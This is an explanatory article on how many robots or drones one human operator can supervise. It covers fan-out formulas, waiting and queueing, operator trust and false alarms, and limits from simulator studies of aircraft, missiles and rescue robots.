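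Another 24 people then managed the teams themselves, still in simulation. (The number is 23 in the 2003 version of the paper.) Three goals were present at any time, and a new one appeared whenever a robot collected one, until the team had collected nine. The operator could switch to any robot by clicking on it. Any robot could collect any goal, so the robots were no longer fully independent.

In the simplest mazes, the predicted and actual times agreed closely. Teams with more route-planning robots generally finished sooner, as predicted. Each combination of team and difficulty had only 9 to 15 sessions, so close agreement in any one case is weak evidence. The consistent ranking of the teams is more convincing, and it may be enough for a designer choosing between them.

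The large errors came with teams of two or three intersection-command robots in complex mazes, which people finished much faster than predicted. People could not keep three such robots moving through a maze full of dead ends, so most stopped trying. They posted the robots in different parts of the maze and guided a robot only when a goal appeared near it. Otherwise, they ignored that robot and attended to the others. Crandall and colleagues compare this to a "zone defense" in sport.

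The prediction could not account for this strategy, because it treated each robot as having its own goals. A robot parked in an empty corner scores zero on the performance measure, since it isn't moving closer to a goal. But it is useful there, because it can save another robot a long trip if the next goal appears nearby. It also takes none of the operator's time while it waits.

When robots can do one another's work, a calculation that assumes the robots work independently can underestimate what one person will achieve with them. Operators probably use this strategy outside this experiment too. Nehme and Cummings describe operators grouping vehicles to simplify supervision, for instance by separating those on the coast from those inland.

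The failed predictions still identified the overloaded operators. In those cases, the calculation predicted that two robots would do as well as three, meaning the operator would have no useful attention left for the third. People got more out of the third robot than predicted, but only by leaving robots idle until a goal appeared nearby.

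## How much do waiting robots lower the limit?

In 2008 Cummings and Mitchell added a term for waiting to the fan-out formula. Using data from people supervising four simulated aircraft, they found that this lowered the predicted limit by between 36% and 67%.

### Why robots wait

People can switch between tasks quickly, but they can solve only one complex problem at a time, so robots that stop at the same time have to wait their turn.

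A robot may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Noticing depends on situation awareness, which is the operator's knowledge of what each robot is doing, what that means and what will happen next. An operator with too much to do loses track of some robots, while one with too little to do may get bored or assume that the automation is working properly. Either way, a robot can stand idle for minutes even if no other robot needs attention.

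Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of waiting:

- **Interaction wait:** the operator is attending to the robot, but its performance stays poor until they have worked out the problem and sent a command.
- **Queue wait:** the operator is busy with another robot.
- **Situation awareness wait:** the robot needs help and the operator doesn't realise it.

Interaction wait is already part of interaction time (IT). The new term, wait time (WT), is the sum of the other two:

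FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The example robot has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds. If it also waits 20 seconds each time it needs help, its fan-out falls from 4 to 60/(20 + 20) + 1, or 2.5, the same as if its interaction time had doubled.

Counting waiting time in the formula makes sense if the operator is idle during the wait, because they could have spent that time on the robot. When robots queue, however, the same time is counted twice. While robot B waits, the operator is working on robot A, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as a more conservative upper limit and do not claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person can control.

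### Twelve operators with four aircraft each

Twelve people took part in the experiment. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones professionally. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four simulated aircraft in two half-hour sessions.

The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets. At each target, the operator or the automation had to arm and fire a weapon within a 30-second window. The operator also had to change the plan in response to events such as the appearance of a new target or danger area. One session had seven such events and the other had 13, some of them in groups of two or three within a minute.

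Three people used each of four versions of the scheduling display:

| Version | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets, deadlines and arrival times in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | Highlighted busy periods on the timeline and recommended schedule changes |
| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

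*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment more fully. The waits below are totals for a half-hour session, so they can't be used in the formula with a neglect time of 60 seconds per cycle. The last column shows the correlation between each wait and the operator's score, where −1 would mean that longer waits always went with lower scores.

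| Wait | Mean (s) | Range (s) | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 | 19–299 | −0.26 |
| Queue | 35.0 | 0–182 | −0.59 |
| Situation awareness | 263.7 | 10–831 | −0.89 |

Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the sessions with seven events and 72% in those with 13. This increase in share was not statistically significant, but the increase in total time lost this way was. The share of waiting caused by queues also rose, from 5% to 11%. Interaction waits barely changed with the number of events, but they were shorter in the two most automated versions.

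Cummings and Mitchell calculated how far predicted capacity fell for the busier sessions. It fell by 36% even with the superactive version, which should have left the operator little to do. A 36% fall would reduce the example robot's fan-out from 4 to about 2.6, and a 67% fall would reduce it to 1.3.

### Why the recommendations made things worse

In the busier sessions, the active version had the longest waits and the lowest scores. Cummings and Mitchell had expected the passive and active versions to have the least unnoticed waiting, because both kept the operator involved.

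Its software searched the next 15 minutes for periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once. It highlighted these bottlenecks and recommended asking for a later deadline at one of the targets. The operator could make this request with any version of the display. Approval was almost certain 15 minutes before a deadline and impossible just before it.

People using the active version made far more of these requests than the others. Cummings and Mitchell explain in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that these operators became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. Each recommendation solved one conflict without considering the others, so accepting it could create another conflict later. Predictions for the next five minutes were fairly reliable and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less so, but the display didn't show the difference,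 and overloaded operators treated all of them as equally likely.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, people using the two timeline versions without automatic firing often stopped looking at the map. They flew aircraft straight through danger areas, or tried to fire at a target when the aircraft was circling a different one. In the active version, because of this neglect, several hard replanning problems piled up late in the session. People with the plain table had to keep looking back and forth between it and the clock on the map screen. They felt busy throughout, but their unnoticed waiting did not increase significantly in the harder session.

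The recommendations did harm only when the operator was short of time. With seven events, the four versions produced similar scores. Mitchell and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to this design, which did not limit how many future bottlenecks it highlighted or indicate uncertainty.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Three people used each version, so one weak operator could have made a display look bad. The overall difference in scores between versions fell just short of statistical significance, although the active version scored significantly lower than the superactive one in the busier sessions. The comparison between displays is therefore much less certain than the effect of adding events, which all 12 people experienced.

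The fall in capacity is also calculated from the formula. Adding any wait to the formula lowers the result, and the experiment supplied only the length of the wait. Every participant supervised four aircraft, so the experiment didn't test whether people would do better with two or three.

The strong correlation between unnoticed waiting and low scores comes partly from how the researchers measured waiting. When an aircraft missed a target, they added 30 seconds to its waiting time, and the operator also lost the points for that target. They treated missed damage inspections similarly, adding 45 seconds.

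The share attributed to lost awareness may also be too high. The researchers counted a wait as interaction if the operator was attending to that aircraft, as queueing if the operator was busy with another and moved on to it promptly afterwards, and as lost awareness in all other cases. But an operator may knowingly leave an aircraft waiting. One overloaded participant gave up on an aircraft's targets and left it circling for more than seven minutes while successfully managing others. Most of that time would count as lost awareness under this rule, although the choice was sensible. Another participant tried to keep all four aircraft going, left one circling for nearly five minutes without realising that it had stopped following its plan, and missed six targets.

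The simulation ran about four times faster than a real mission, so problems came closer together, but people could not think any faster. Real operators might therefore have shorter queues. Mitchell and colleagues defend the pace by arguing that the simulated task was otherwise easier than a real one. They also expect more training and a better display to reduce unnoticed waiting, though they think it would still make up the largest part of waiting time.

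From this they conclude that there will always be a clear limit to the number of vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. The experiment is too small to establish this, but it does show that faster interactions won't remove most of the waiting if operators don't know which aircraft needs them. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of automated road vehicles, attributes the wide range of published limits, from two vehicles to 12, largely to experiments that mix monitoring with interaction. Its 24 participants therefore monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles without interacting with them.

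Cummings and Mitchell couldn't tell from mouse movements when operators had finished recovering an aircraft's context, so their interaction times include that stage. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, offer indirect evidence that it matters. They analysed data from 10 pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones and rerouted them around closed airspace. The time a pilot took to issue the first new route helped predict all four workload ratings they modelled. They attribute this to the effort of reorienting, but that time also includes planning the route. The pilots also spoke their commands to a researcher, who operated the controls.

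### Is 70% busy the limit?

Utilisation is the share of total time the operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell repeat a common rule that performance gets significantly worse when utilisation exceeds 70%. They cite three earlier works for it, including a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, but their experiment did not test the rule.

In a larger study, *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010), 74 people supervised a mixed fleet of simulated vehicles. The busier people were, the longer vehicles waited because of poorly divided attention. Adding this relationship to a computer simulation of the operator made the simulation reproduce the data more accurately and improved its predictions for other mixes of vehicles. This is good evidence that waits grow as people get busier, but it doesn't establish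 that trouble starts at 70%.

Some models assume that people also work at a different speed when they are busy. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of such models, gives fatigue and arousal as reasons why an operator's efficiency changes with recent workload. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) proposes a remedy. After each task, if utilisation is above a threshold, the software suggests a rest just long enough to bring it down to its best value:

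rest = τ × ln(current utilisation / best utilisation)

The time constant τ sets how quickly the effect of recent work fades. If τ were five minutes and the best value were 70%, an operator at 90% would rest for about 75 seconds. The method takes the best value as an input, so it isn't evidence that the value is 70%.

Averaging utilisation over too long a period can also hide overload. An operator who is idle for half an hour and overwhelmed for the next half-hour averages 50%, well below the supposed limit, even though robots may have waited throughout the second half-hour.

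### A queue with one operator

Even a tireless operator who notices immediately when a robot needs attention will keep some robots waiting. The figures in this part are new calculations for the example robots, not published results. They use a standard queueing model with one server (the operator) and a fixed number of customers (the robots).

Suppose one operator supervises four robots. Each robot runs for an average of 60 seconds, then stops and needs an average of 20 seconds of the operator's attention before it can run again. Both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones occasional. The operator helps robots in the order they stop.

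When all four robots are running, one stops every 15 seconds on average. When only two are running, one stops every 30 seconds. The operator finishes an interaction every 20 seconds on average for as long as any robot needs help. Over a long session, the number of stopped robots must rise from one level to the next as often as it falls back, which fixes the share of time spent at each level:

| Robots stopped | Relative weight | Share of time |
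|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21% |
| 1 | 4/3 | 27% |
| 2 | 4/3 | 27% |
| 3 | 8/9 | 18% |
| 4 | 8/27 | 6% |

The operator is idle only when all four robots are running, which is 21% of the time, so utilisation is 79%. At 20 seconds per interaction, the operator completes one about every 25 seconds, and each robot is helped about every 101 seconds. In that time, a robot runs for 60 seconds, receives help for 20 and waits for about 21. On average, about 2.4 robots are running.

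If the times were fixed, three robots would always be running and the operator would always be busy. With random times, the operator has nothing to do for about a fifth of the session, and at least one robot is waiting in the queue for just over half of it.

The same model gives these results for other team sizes:

| Robots | Utilisation | Robots running | Running or receiving help | Wait per cycle (s) |
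|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 79% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 21 |
| 5 | 89% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 32 |
| 6 | 95% | 2.8 | 3.8 | 47 |
| 8 | 99% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 81 |

However many robots the operator has, the number running or receiving help never exceeds 4, the fan-out given by the basic equation. It approaches 4 only as the operator's utilisation approaches 100%. Getting close to 4 takes about eight robots, most of which are waiting or receiving help at any moment. A fifth robot adds only about 0.3 to the average number running.

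If the 70% rule holds, the operator should have three of these robots. But the waits in the table grow steadily, with no jump at 70%. The model does not include fatigue, stress or lost awareness, so when robots wait longer under busy operators, some of the delay is ordinary queueing that would occur even if the operators worked as well as ever.

The table also shows that the wait depends on the size of the team, which makes the revised formula harder to use. With four robots the wait is 21 seconds, and the formula gives a fan-out of about 2.5, which suggests cutting the team to two. With three robots the wait drops to 12 seconds, and the formula gives 2.9. A designer who measures waits with a large team and treats them as fixed will underestimate how many robots the operator can manage.

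Better timing could recover some of the lost capacity. *Reverse to Advance* suggests staggering robots' work so that fewer need help at once, and pausing only the robot that is waiting. It did not test this with several robots. Sharing a fleet among several operators would also change the queue of robots waiting for help.

Delays in noticing stopped robots reduce both the number running and the operator's utilisation. Suppose the operator of the four robots takes an average of 30 seconds to notice each stopped robot. The average number running falls from 2.4 to 1.9, and total waiting rises from 21 seconds per cycle to about 44. Utilisation drops from 79% to 64%, because the operator does no work on a stopped robot before noticing it. A manager who looked only at utilisation might conclude that this operator could supervise another robot.

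## How does the operator's trust in the robots change the limit?

Operators who misjudge how long a robot can work alone keep fewer robots busy than the robots' abilities would allow. They give a robot attention it doesn't need if they trust it too little, and leave it standing idle if they trust it too much. Experiments published in 2025 found that the usual fan-out formulas, which don't separate the robot's ability from the operator's judgement, overestimate how many robots one person can supervise.

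Olsen and Wood had seen signs of the problem in 2004, when people redirected robots early and set them short goals. Redirecting early often made sense because it kept robots out of dead ends. But people set short goals because they didn't trust the robots to get around small obstacles, and so they used only part of the robots' ability.

Distrust can also take up attention without changing what the robot does. Olsen and Wood describe an operator who doubts a robot's odometer and watches to make sure it doesn't overshoot. The example robot from earlier needs 20 seconds of instruction and then runs for 60. If the operator spends 20 of those 60 seconds watching it, the robot takes up 40 seconds of the operator's time in every 80, and fan-out falls from 4 to 2. The robot works for as long as before, so the distrust doesn't show up in its activity time. The extra attention appears as higher interaction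 effort, which a designer could wrongly blame on the interface.

Olsen and Wood acknowledged that people would trust real robots less than simulated ones, but they expected this to shorten activity times without making the equation wrong. Their expectation fits operators who redirect robots early and give them short goals. Operators who watch the robots would lengthen interaction time instead.

### Two quantities in place of neglect time

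In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time mixes up the robot's abilities with the human's. They replace it with two quantities: how long a robot can operate without help, and how long the human estimates it can. Michael Goodrich, who worked on the original neglect curves, was one of the team.

In this model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound, called potential fan-out. The fan-out people actually achieve falls further below this bound the more the operator misjudges the robot's ability.

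The example robot shows why a gap in either direction is harmful. The calculations below are new and use the same split, but they are not the equations that Perkins and colleagues tested. Let S be the robot's self-sufficient time, 60 seconds, and E the operator's estimate of it. Interaction time (IT) is 20 seconds, and the robot keeps working while it receives instructions. Potential fan-out is (S + IT) / IT, or 4.

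Suppose three operators each have four of these robots. The first thinks a robot can work alone for only 30 seconds and gives it jobs of that length. The second estimates correctly. The third gives full-length jobs but expects them to last 120 seconds, so returns a minute after the robot has stopped.

| Operator's estimate (s) | Formula with the robot's 60 s | Formula with the operator's estimate | Robots actually working |
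|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 120 | 4 | 7 | 2.3 |

The cautious operator is always busy. Going round all four robots takes 80 seconds, and in that time each robot gets 20 seconds of attention, works alone for 30 and stands still for the other 30. The overconfident operator is free for 60 seconds out of every 140, and each robot works for 80 of those 140 seconds.

The basic formula is right only for the second operator. If a designer uses the robot's own neglect time, the result is too high for the other two. If the designer uses the operator's estimate of that time, the result is right for the cautious operator but three times the true figure for the overconfident one.

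More robots would help the overconfident operator but not the cautious one. With seven robots, the overconfident operator would always be busy and would have four of them working on average. The cautious operator would still have 2.5 working, because each 20-second visit produces only 50 seconds of work.

This is also why potential fan-out is a ceiling. A 20-second visit can produce at most 80 seconds of work, however long the operator then stays away, so one person can keep at most four of these robots working on average. The ordinary formula has no such ceiling if it uses the time between visits. For an operator who returned every ten minutes, it would give a fan-out of 31, even though every robot would stand still for most of those ten minutes.

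Robots also lose working time when the operator's timing is right only on average. Suppose the operator returns to a robot after 30 seconds half of the time and after 90 seconds the other half. The average is the correct 60 seconds, but the late visits leave robots idle and the early visits don't recover that time. Even without queues, only about 3.25 of the four robots would be working on average.

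Better robots help only if the operator notices the improvement. If the time a robot can work unattended doubles to 120 seconds, potential fan-out rises from 4 to 7, but an operator who still assigns 60-second jobs will keep only four robots working. In the doctoral dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) likewise concludes from three experiments that the limit depends on how well the robot's capability matches the human's use of attention, not on autonomy alone. Perkins also extends the model to robots that take commands as a group.

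### Robots in an escape room

To test the model, researchers need to know what an operator believes about each robot, which ordinary simulations don't record. In *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) reviewed 17 earlier simulations and judged that five tried to control and measure how long a robot or agent worked alone, and that only one tried to separate out all the attention a person gave it, including time spent watching without giving commands.

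They therefore built two simulations modelled on escape rooms, in which players solve a chain of puzzles to get out before time runs out. In the first, a player directs a set of identical robots around a flat map. The robots carry keys, which are coloured letters, to locks that each need a particular set. Opening one lock can reveal keys for another. A player who uses only one robot will run out of time.

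During each interaction, the player estimates how long that robot will work independently. The player then returns to an overview map that shows each robot's estimated position, not its actual one. Each robot also has a countdown timer based on the estimate. The computer records the number of active robots every second to measure fan-out.

These robots travel in straight lines without obstacles, so their self-sufficient time is the distance of the trip divided by their speed. The new model uses the difference between this time and the player's estimate of it.

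The second simulation is less predictable. Robots have to find their way around walls, one another and traffic that the player doesn't control, and they see only two squares in each direction. Players can queue several tasks for a robot, such as searching a room for a key of a certain colour and taking it to a door. In some trials, the robots send messages when they have no task, take another route or run into a problem with a path or a key.

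According to *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, the simulations support several of the more popular scalability models and the group's own variant. The two 2025 conference studies probably used these simulations or closely related ones.

 The two conference studies of 2025 probably used these simulations or close relatives of them.

In the first study, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues compared their model with the two most common fan-out models. Both older models overestimated the number of robots people kept working, and the new one came closer. The second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), used a new test domain in which the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the interaction all added uncertainty. The new model was again more accurate. After a correction for measurement error, it was also bounded, meaning that potential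 fan-out acted as a ceiling, which the older models lacked.

The second escape room suggests why such a correction might be necessary. If the player interrupts a robot, nobody can observe how long it would have kept working, so the software estimates this by adding the time it had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path without detours. In heavy traffic, this estimate can be too low. If a robot with an estimated time of 60 seconds regularly needs 75 because of detours, a good operator could keep 4.75 robots working, above the supposed limit of 4.

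The results support the idea that human judgement accounts for part of the missing fan-out. They are weaker evidence that the model can predict a new team's performance. In the escape rooms, the players' estimates and the count of active robots come from the same session, so the model uses information about those players that the older formulas don't. A harder test would be to use estimates from one session to predict fan-out in another.

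The first escape room also leaves out some effects that distrust has outside the laboratory. Players can't watch their robots continuously, so they can't waste attention by doing so. The timers remind them when to return, which should reduce the waits caused when an operator loses track of a robot. And since a trip takes a fixed time, players who estimate it wrongly are more likely to have misjudged the distance than to have doubted whether the robot will cope.

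In simulations, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. This appears to conflict with the effect described above, but a managed team can include robots that are not working. The overconfident operator with seven robots manages more than the potential fan-out of 4, although only four are working on average. The simulation varied the spread of interaction and neglect times and the order of service, but not errors of human judgement.

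### When an early check is sensible

A short absence doesn't always mean that the operator has underestimated the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* describes the human part of the model as an estimate of time, while Perkins's dissertation calls it an attentional strategy. An operator's strategy can differ from their estimate, because they may know exactly what a robot can do and still return early to be safe.

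Suppose the example robot runs for 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. An operator who wants a 90% chance of finding it still moving has to return within about 41 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about 3. For a 99% chance, the operator has to return within 25 seconds, and fan-out drops to about 2.3. The 99% target is too cautious if a stopped robot only loses a little time, but the lower fan-out may be worth accepting if the robot might block a fire exit. In that case, training the operator to trust the robot more would raise fan-out but make the work less safe.

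The count of active robots also doesn't show the benefit of correcting a robot that is heading for a dead end. In both escape rooms, any activity counts as acceptable performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key to a door counts as working, even though stepping in to correct it is a good use of the operator's attention.

### False alarms and mistaken interventions

Some interventions are mistakes, and they waste the operator's time. The original model leaves them out because it assumes that the operator attends to each robot only when its performance requires it. Elara (2011) added these mistaken interactions to the model in *Towards quantifying false alarms for effective human robot interactions*, which calls them false alarms and defines two measures of them, false alarm time and false alarm demand.

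In *Experimenting False Alarm Demand for Human Robot Interactions in Humanoid Soccer Robots*, Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues (2009) extended the original model to include false positives and false negatives. In supervision, a false positive would be an intervention that the robot didn't need, and a false negative would be a failure to help a robot in trouble. They tested the extended model with real and simulated humanoid soccer robots, some under direct control and some that travelled by themselves from point to point. The extended model estimated the robots' performance better than the original where false alarms were common.

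A year later, *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) redefined fan-out to include the demands of false alarms. This significantly lowered the predicted number of robots in every case tested, with real and simulated robots and with both teleoperation and partial autonomy. As with the wait-time term, some drop was inevitable, and the experiments measured only the size of the added demand.

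Unnecessary checks can reduce fan-out considerably. If the operator checks each example robot once during its 60-second run, spends 10 seconds finding that nothing is wrong, and leaves it running, the robot takes 30 seconds of attention in every 80, and fan-out falls from 4 to about 2.7. If a two-second glance is enough, fan-out falls only to about 3.6. A display that lets the operator see quickly that a robot is fine can therefore recover much of the loss, even if the operator trusts the robots no more than before.

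An operator can reduce unnecessary checks by intervening less readily, but will then probably miss more robots that need help. *False Alarm Metrics for Human-Robot Interactions in Service Robots* (Elara and colleagues, 2010) treats mistaken interactions as a cause of accidents. It classifies robots by risk using an adapted receiver operating characteristic curve, a signal-processing graph that plots a detector's correct detections against its false alarms.

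False positives and false negatives overlap with the quantities in the Perkins model. An unnecessary check is a false positive, and it can also result from an estimate that was too short. A neglected robot that has stopped is a false negative, and its idle time may already be counted in the wait time in other versions of the formula. A designer who subtracted for each of these separately would count some time twice.

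### Measuring trust before deployment

The robot's part is easier to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood abandoned the procedure of timing a robot on its own, but it measures roughly what potential fan-out requires. It can still give an upper limit if the test ground is as difficult as the real one.

Measuring the operator's part requires tests with people, preferably those who will do the job. A designer could ask them to estimate each robot's running time, as in the escape room, and compare their answers with the true times. This would at least show whether they tend to return too early or too late. An operator who returns too early needs a reason to trust the robot, such as experience with it or a view of its planned path, while one who returns too late needs an alert when the robot stops.

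A trial with one robot may mislead, though. The operator may check the robot often simply because they have nothing else to do, but leave it alone for much longer when five others need help. The trial therefore has to keep the operator about as busy as the real job would.

Task difficulty also affects false alarms. *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2010), another paper from Elara's group, compared two soccer tasks. The more complex one produced more false alarm demand and poorer robot performance. A false alarm rate measured in an easy trial would therefore be too low for a harder job.

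Trust is also likely to change after deployment. People have little reason to be careful with a simulated robot that never breaks anything, but one serious crash in the first week could make them check far more often than they did in any trial. A designer can measure potential fan-out once for a given robot and setting, but would have to remeasure the operators' estimates as they gain experience.

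## How many robots have operators supervised in practice?

In simulators, one person has supervised up to about 12 vehicles before performance fell, though the limit was often four or five. The range is wider with real machines. A Predator drone needs a crew of two or three, while the robotaxi company Waymo has more than 40 cars for each remote assistant on duty. Much of the difference depends on how much work the person still has to do. But Waymo's figure is a staffing ratio, and nobody has measured how many of its cars one assistant could handle.

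### Nine studies of aircraft and missiles

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares nine simulator studies by the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively. Cummings and colleagues divided the work of controlling a vehicle into three layers. Motion control keeps the vehicle stable. Navigation keeps it on its route, on time and clear of danger areas. Mission management covers the sensors, the targets and the decisions based on sensor data. Each layer depends on the ones before it, since an aircraft must stay in the air to follow a route or use its sensors.

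Software handled motion control in all nine studies, so none shows how many aircraft a person could fly by hand. Dixon and colleagues reported the lowest figure. Their operators could manage only one small drone if they had to both navigate and watch its camera, but could manage two with an autopilot or sound alerts. In studies by Ruff and by Dunlap, operators managed four, with software proposing plans for them to approve.

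The review's figure of five for combat aircraft is a prediction. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and colleagues, 2007) models mission performance using penalties that include fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. It combines data from people in a simulator with simulated annealing, a search method that tries many small changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The best number of aircraft was between two and four, and performance got significantly worse beyond about five. The human data seem to come from the experiment in which everyone supervised four aircraft, so the result for five would be an extrapolation.

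The largest figure, 12, comes from Cummings and Guerlain's study of Tomahawk cruise missiles. In a simulator, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent new targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three performance measures and knew less about what was happening. Cummings and Guerlain didn't test 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so the limit for this task could be anywhere between 12 and 16.

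Whetten and colleagues put the practical range at three operators per robot to 12–16 robots per operator, citing Cummings and colleagues for the upper end. If the 16 comes from the missile study, it is the number at which operators could no longer cope.

Cummings and Guerlain also concluded that an operator being busy more than 70% of the time is a valid warning of a significant drop in performance. Their experiment gives the 70% rule some support, but it tested only three team sizes in one task, so it locates the threshold only roughly.

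The nine figures are not on a common scale. In most of the studies, experts watched the operators and judged whether their performance was acceptable. Cummings and colleagues estimated the levels of automation afterwards, from papers written for other purposes. One of the nine studies covered air traffic controllers, who handled 11 aircraft, but the comparison is only loose because those aircraft have pilots on board.

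### Searching a building with 4, 8 or 12 robots

A more direct way to find the limit is to keep the task the same and change the number of robots. Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues there and at Carnegie Mellon University did this with simulated rescue robots searching for victims. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots and one of three jobs:

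- In the full task, they planned the robots' paths and also used the cameras to look for victims.
- In the exploration task, they only directed the robots to cover as much ground as possible.
- In the search task, they only used the cameras, while the robots followed paths chosen in advance to resemble the ones people had chosen.

In the full task, performance improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to twelve. Workload rose at each step, and each robot contributed less as the team grew.

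Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, used the same three jobs to find out which part of the work caused the limit. With 12 robots, people doing the full task found half as many victims as people who only searched, but explored about as much ground as people who only explored. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that navigation set the limit and should be automated first.

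These results, and the similar one that Velagapudi and colleagues published in 2008, are better treated as a single line of evidence for a limit of 8 to 12 robots. The papers share most of their authors, their team sizes and much of their wording, and they probably draw on overlapping data.

*Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) compared people who watched live video with people who used an asynchronous display, which did not require them to watch each robot at the right moment. Overall performance with 4, 8 and 12 robots was very similar on both displays, and people with live video marked the victims' positions slightly more accurately. An earlier experiment had suggested that the asynchronous display would help with larger teams by easing the time pressure of switching between robots.

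Automating navigation did help. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien, 2010), each of 30 pairs of people supervised 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes. Half of the pairs set the robots' routes themselves. For the other half, the robots planned their own routes, so people only had to search for victims and free robots that got stuck.

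| Average per pair | People set the routes | Robots planned the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored (m²) | 639 | 730 |
| Victims missed after appearing on camera | 43 | 70 |

On average, the pairs that set the routes gave only one set of directions to 7.7 of the 24 robots and none to 4.3. They therefore gave repeated directions to at most about 16 robots, or eight per person, which matches the best team size in the single-operator experiment.

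Automation increased the number of victims found by 29%, far less than the doubling that Wang, Hsu and colleagues saw when people only had to search. The whole gain came from covering more ground, since the number of victims found per square metre did not differ significantly. The gain was probably smaller partly because the robots planned their routes from laser scans alone, without accounting for what their cameras would see. The paths in the earlier search task imitated human ones, and people tend to choose routes that give a good view of a room.

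### The limits side by side

The table compares these results with the usual crews for real search-and-rescue robots and military drones. *Teams*, a chapter of Goodrich and Schultz's online survey, describes those crews.

| System | What people do | What the machine does | Number supervised | Performance | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-and-rescue robot | Steer, interpret pictures, protect the crew | Little on its own | Two or more people per robot | Field trials support the need for two | Real |
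| Predator drone | Fly it, operate the sensors | Flies with some automation | Two or three people per aircraft | Normal crew | Real |
| Small drone | Navigate, watch the camera | Stays stable | 1 | 2 with an autopilot or sound alerts | Simulated |
| Drones with proposed plans | Approve or reject plans | Flies, proposes plans | 4 | Worse with more automation | Simulated |
| Combat aircraft with proposed targets | Approve targets and routes | Flies, proposes both | 4 | Tests went up to 8; more attacks on non-targets | Simulated |
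| Combat aircraft on planned routes | Manage targets and schedule | Flies the route | 2–4 best, about 5 at most | Predicted by a model | Simulated |
| Search munitions | Set goals | Find targets, divide the work | 8 | Researchers judged 8 feasible | Simulated |
| Tomahawk missiles | Redirect to new targets | All flight and navigation | 12 | Significantly worse with 16 | Simulated |
| Rescue robots, full task | Plan paths, search by camera | Drive to set points | 8 | Better than 4 or 12 | Simulated |
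| Rescue robots that plan their own routes | Search by camera, free stuck robots | Explore | 12 per person, in pairs | 29% more victims than with human routes | Simulated |

The numbers in the fourth column measure different things. The eight in the full rescue task is the best of three team sizes, whereas the 12 for self-directed rescue robots is the number each person had and might not be the limit. Some people also had more robots than they could use well. When Whetten and colleagues gave lone operators 14 robots of two types to find bombs and mines, three-quarters rated themselves as unsuccessful or somewhat unsuccessful.

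In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) used a literature search to build a model with the same general pattern as the rescue results. In the model, each extra vehicle contributes less to the mission than the one before, and eventually adding another reduces the total contribution.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Steering a vehicle by hand takes one person's full attention. Its camera may need just as much attention even when the vehicle steers itself, so a drone with a good autopilot can still need a second person. *Teams* reports roboticist Robin Murphy's view that a rescue robot needs at least two operators because of the demands of the task, the shape of the robot and the need to protect its operators.

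Automating navigation seems to raise the number most. In Cummings and colleagues' review, the figures cluster around four or five when software helps with navigation and the operator approves its decisions. The two highest figures for unmanned vehicles, 8 and 12, come from studies with fully automatic navigation. This comparison is weak on its own, because missiles differ from drones in many other ways. But the rescue experiments changed who navigated within the same task, and their results support the same conclusion.

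Less evidence supports letting software make mission decisions unless the operator vetoes them. Cummings and colleagues link the rise to 8–12 vehicles to this kind of automation, but they classify the Tomahawk operators as approving decisions rather than vetoing them. Ruff and colleagues found that people supervising up to four drones performed better, knew more about the situation and trusted the system more when it needed their approval.

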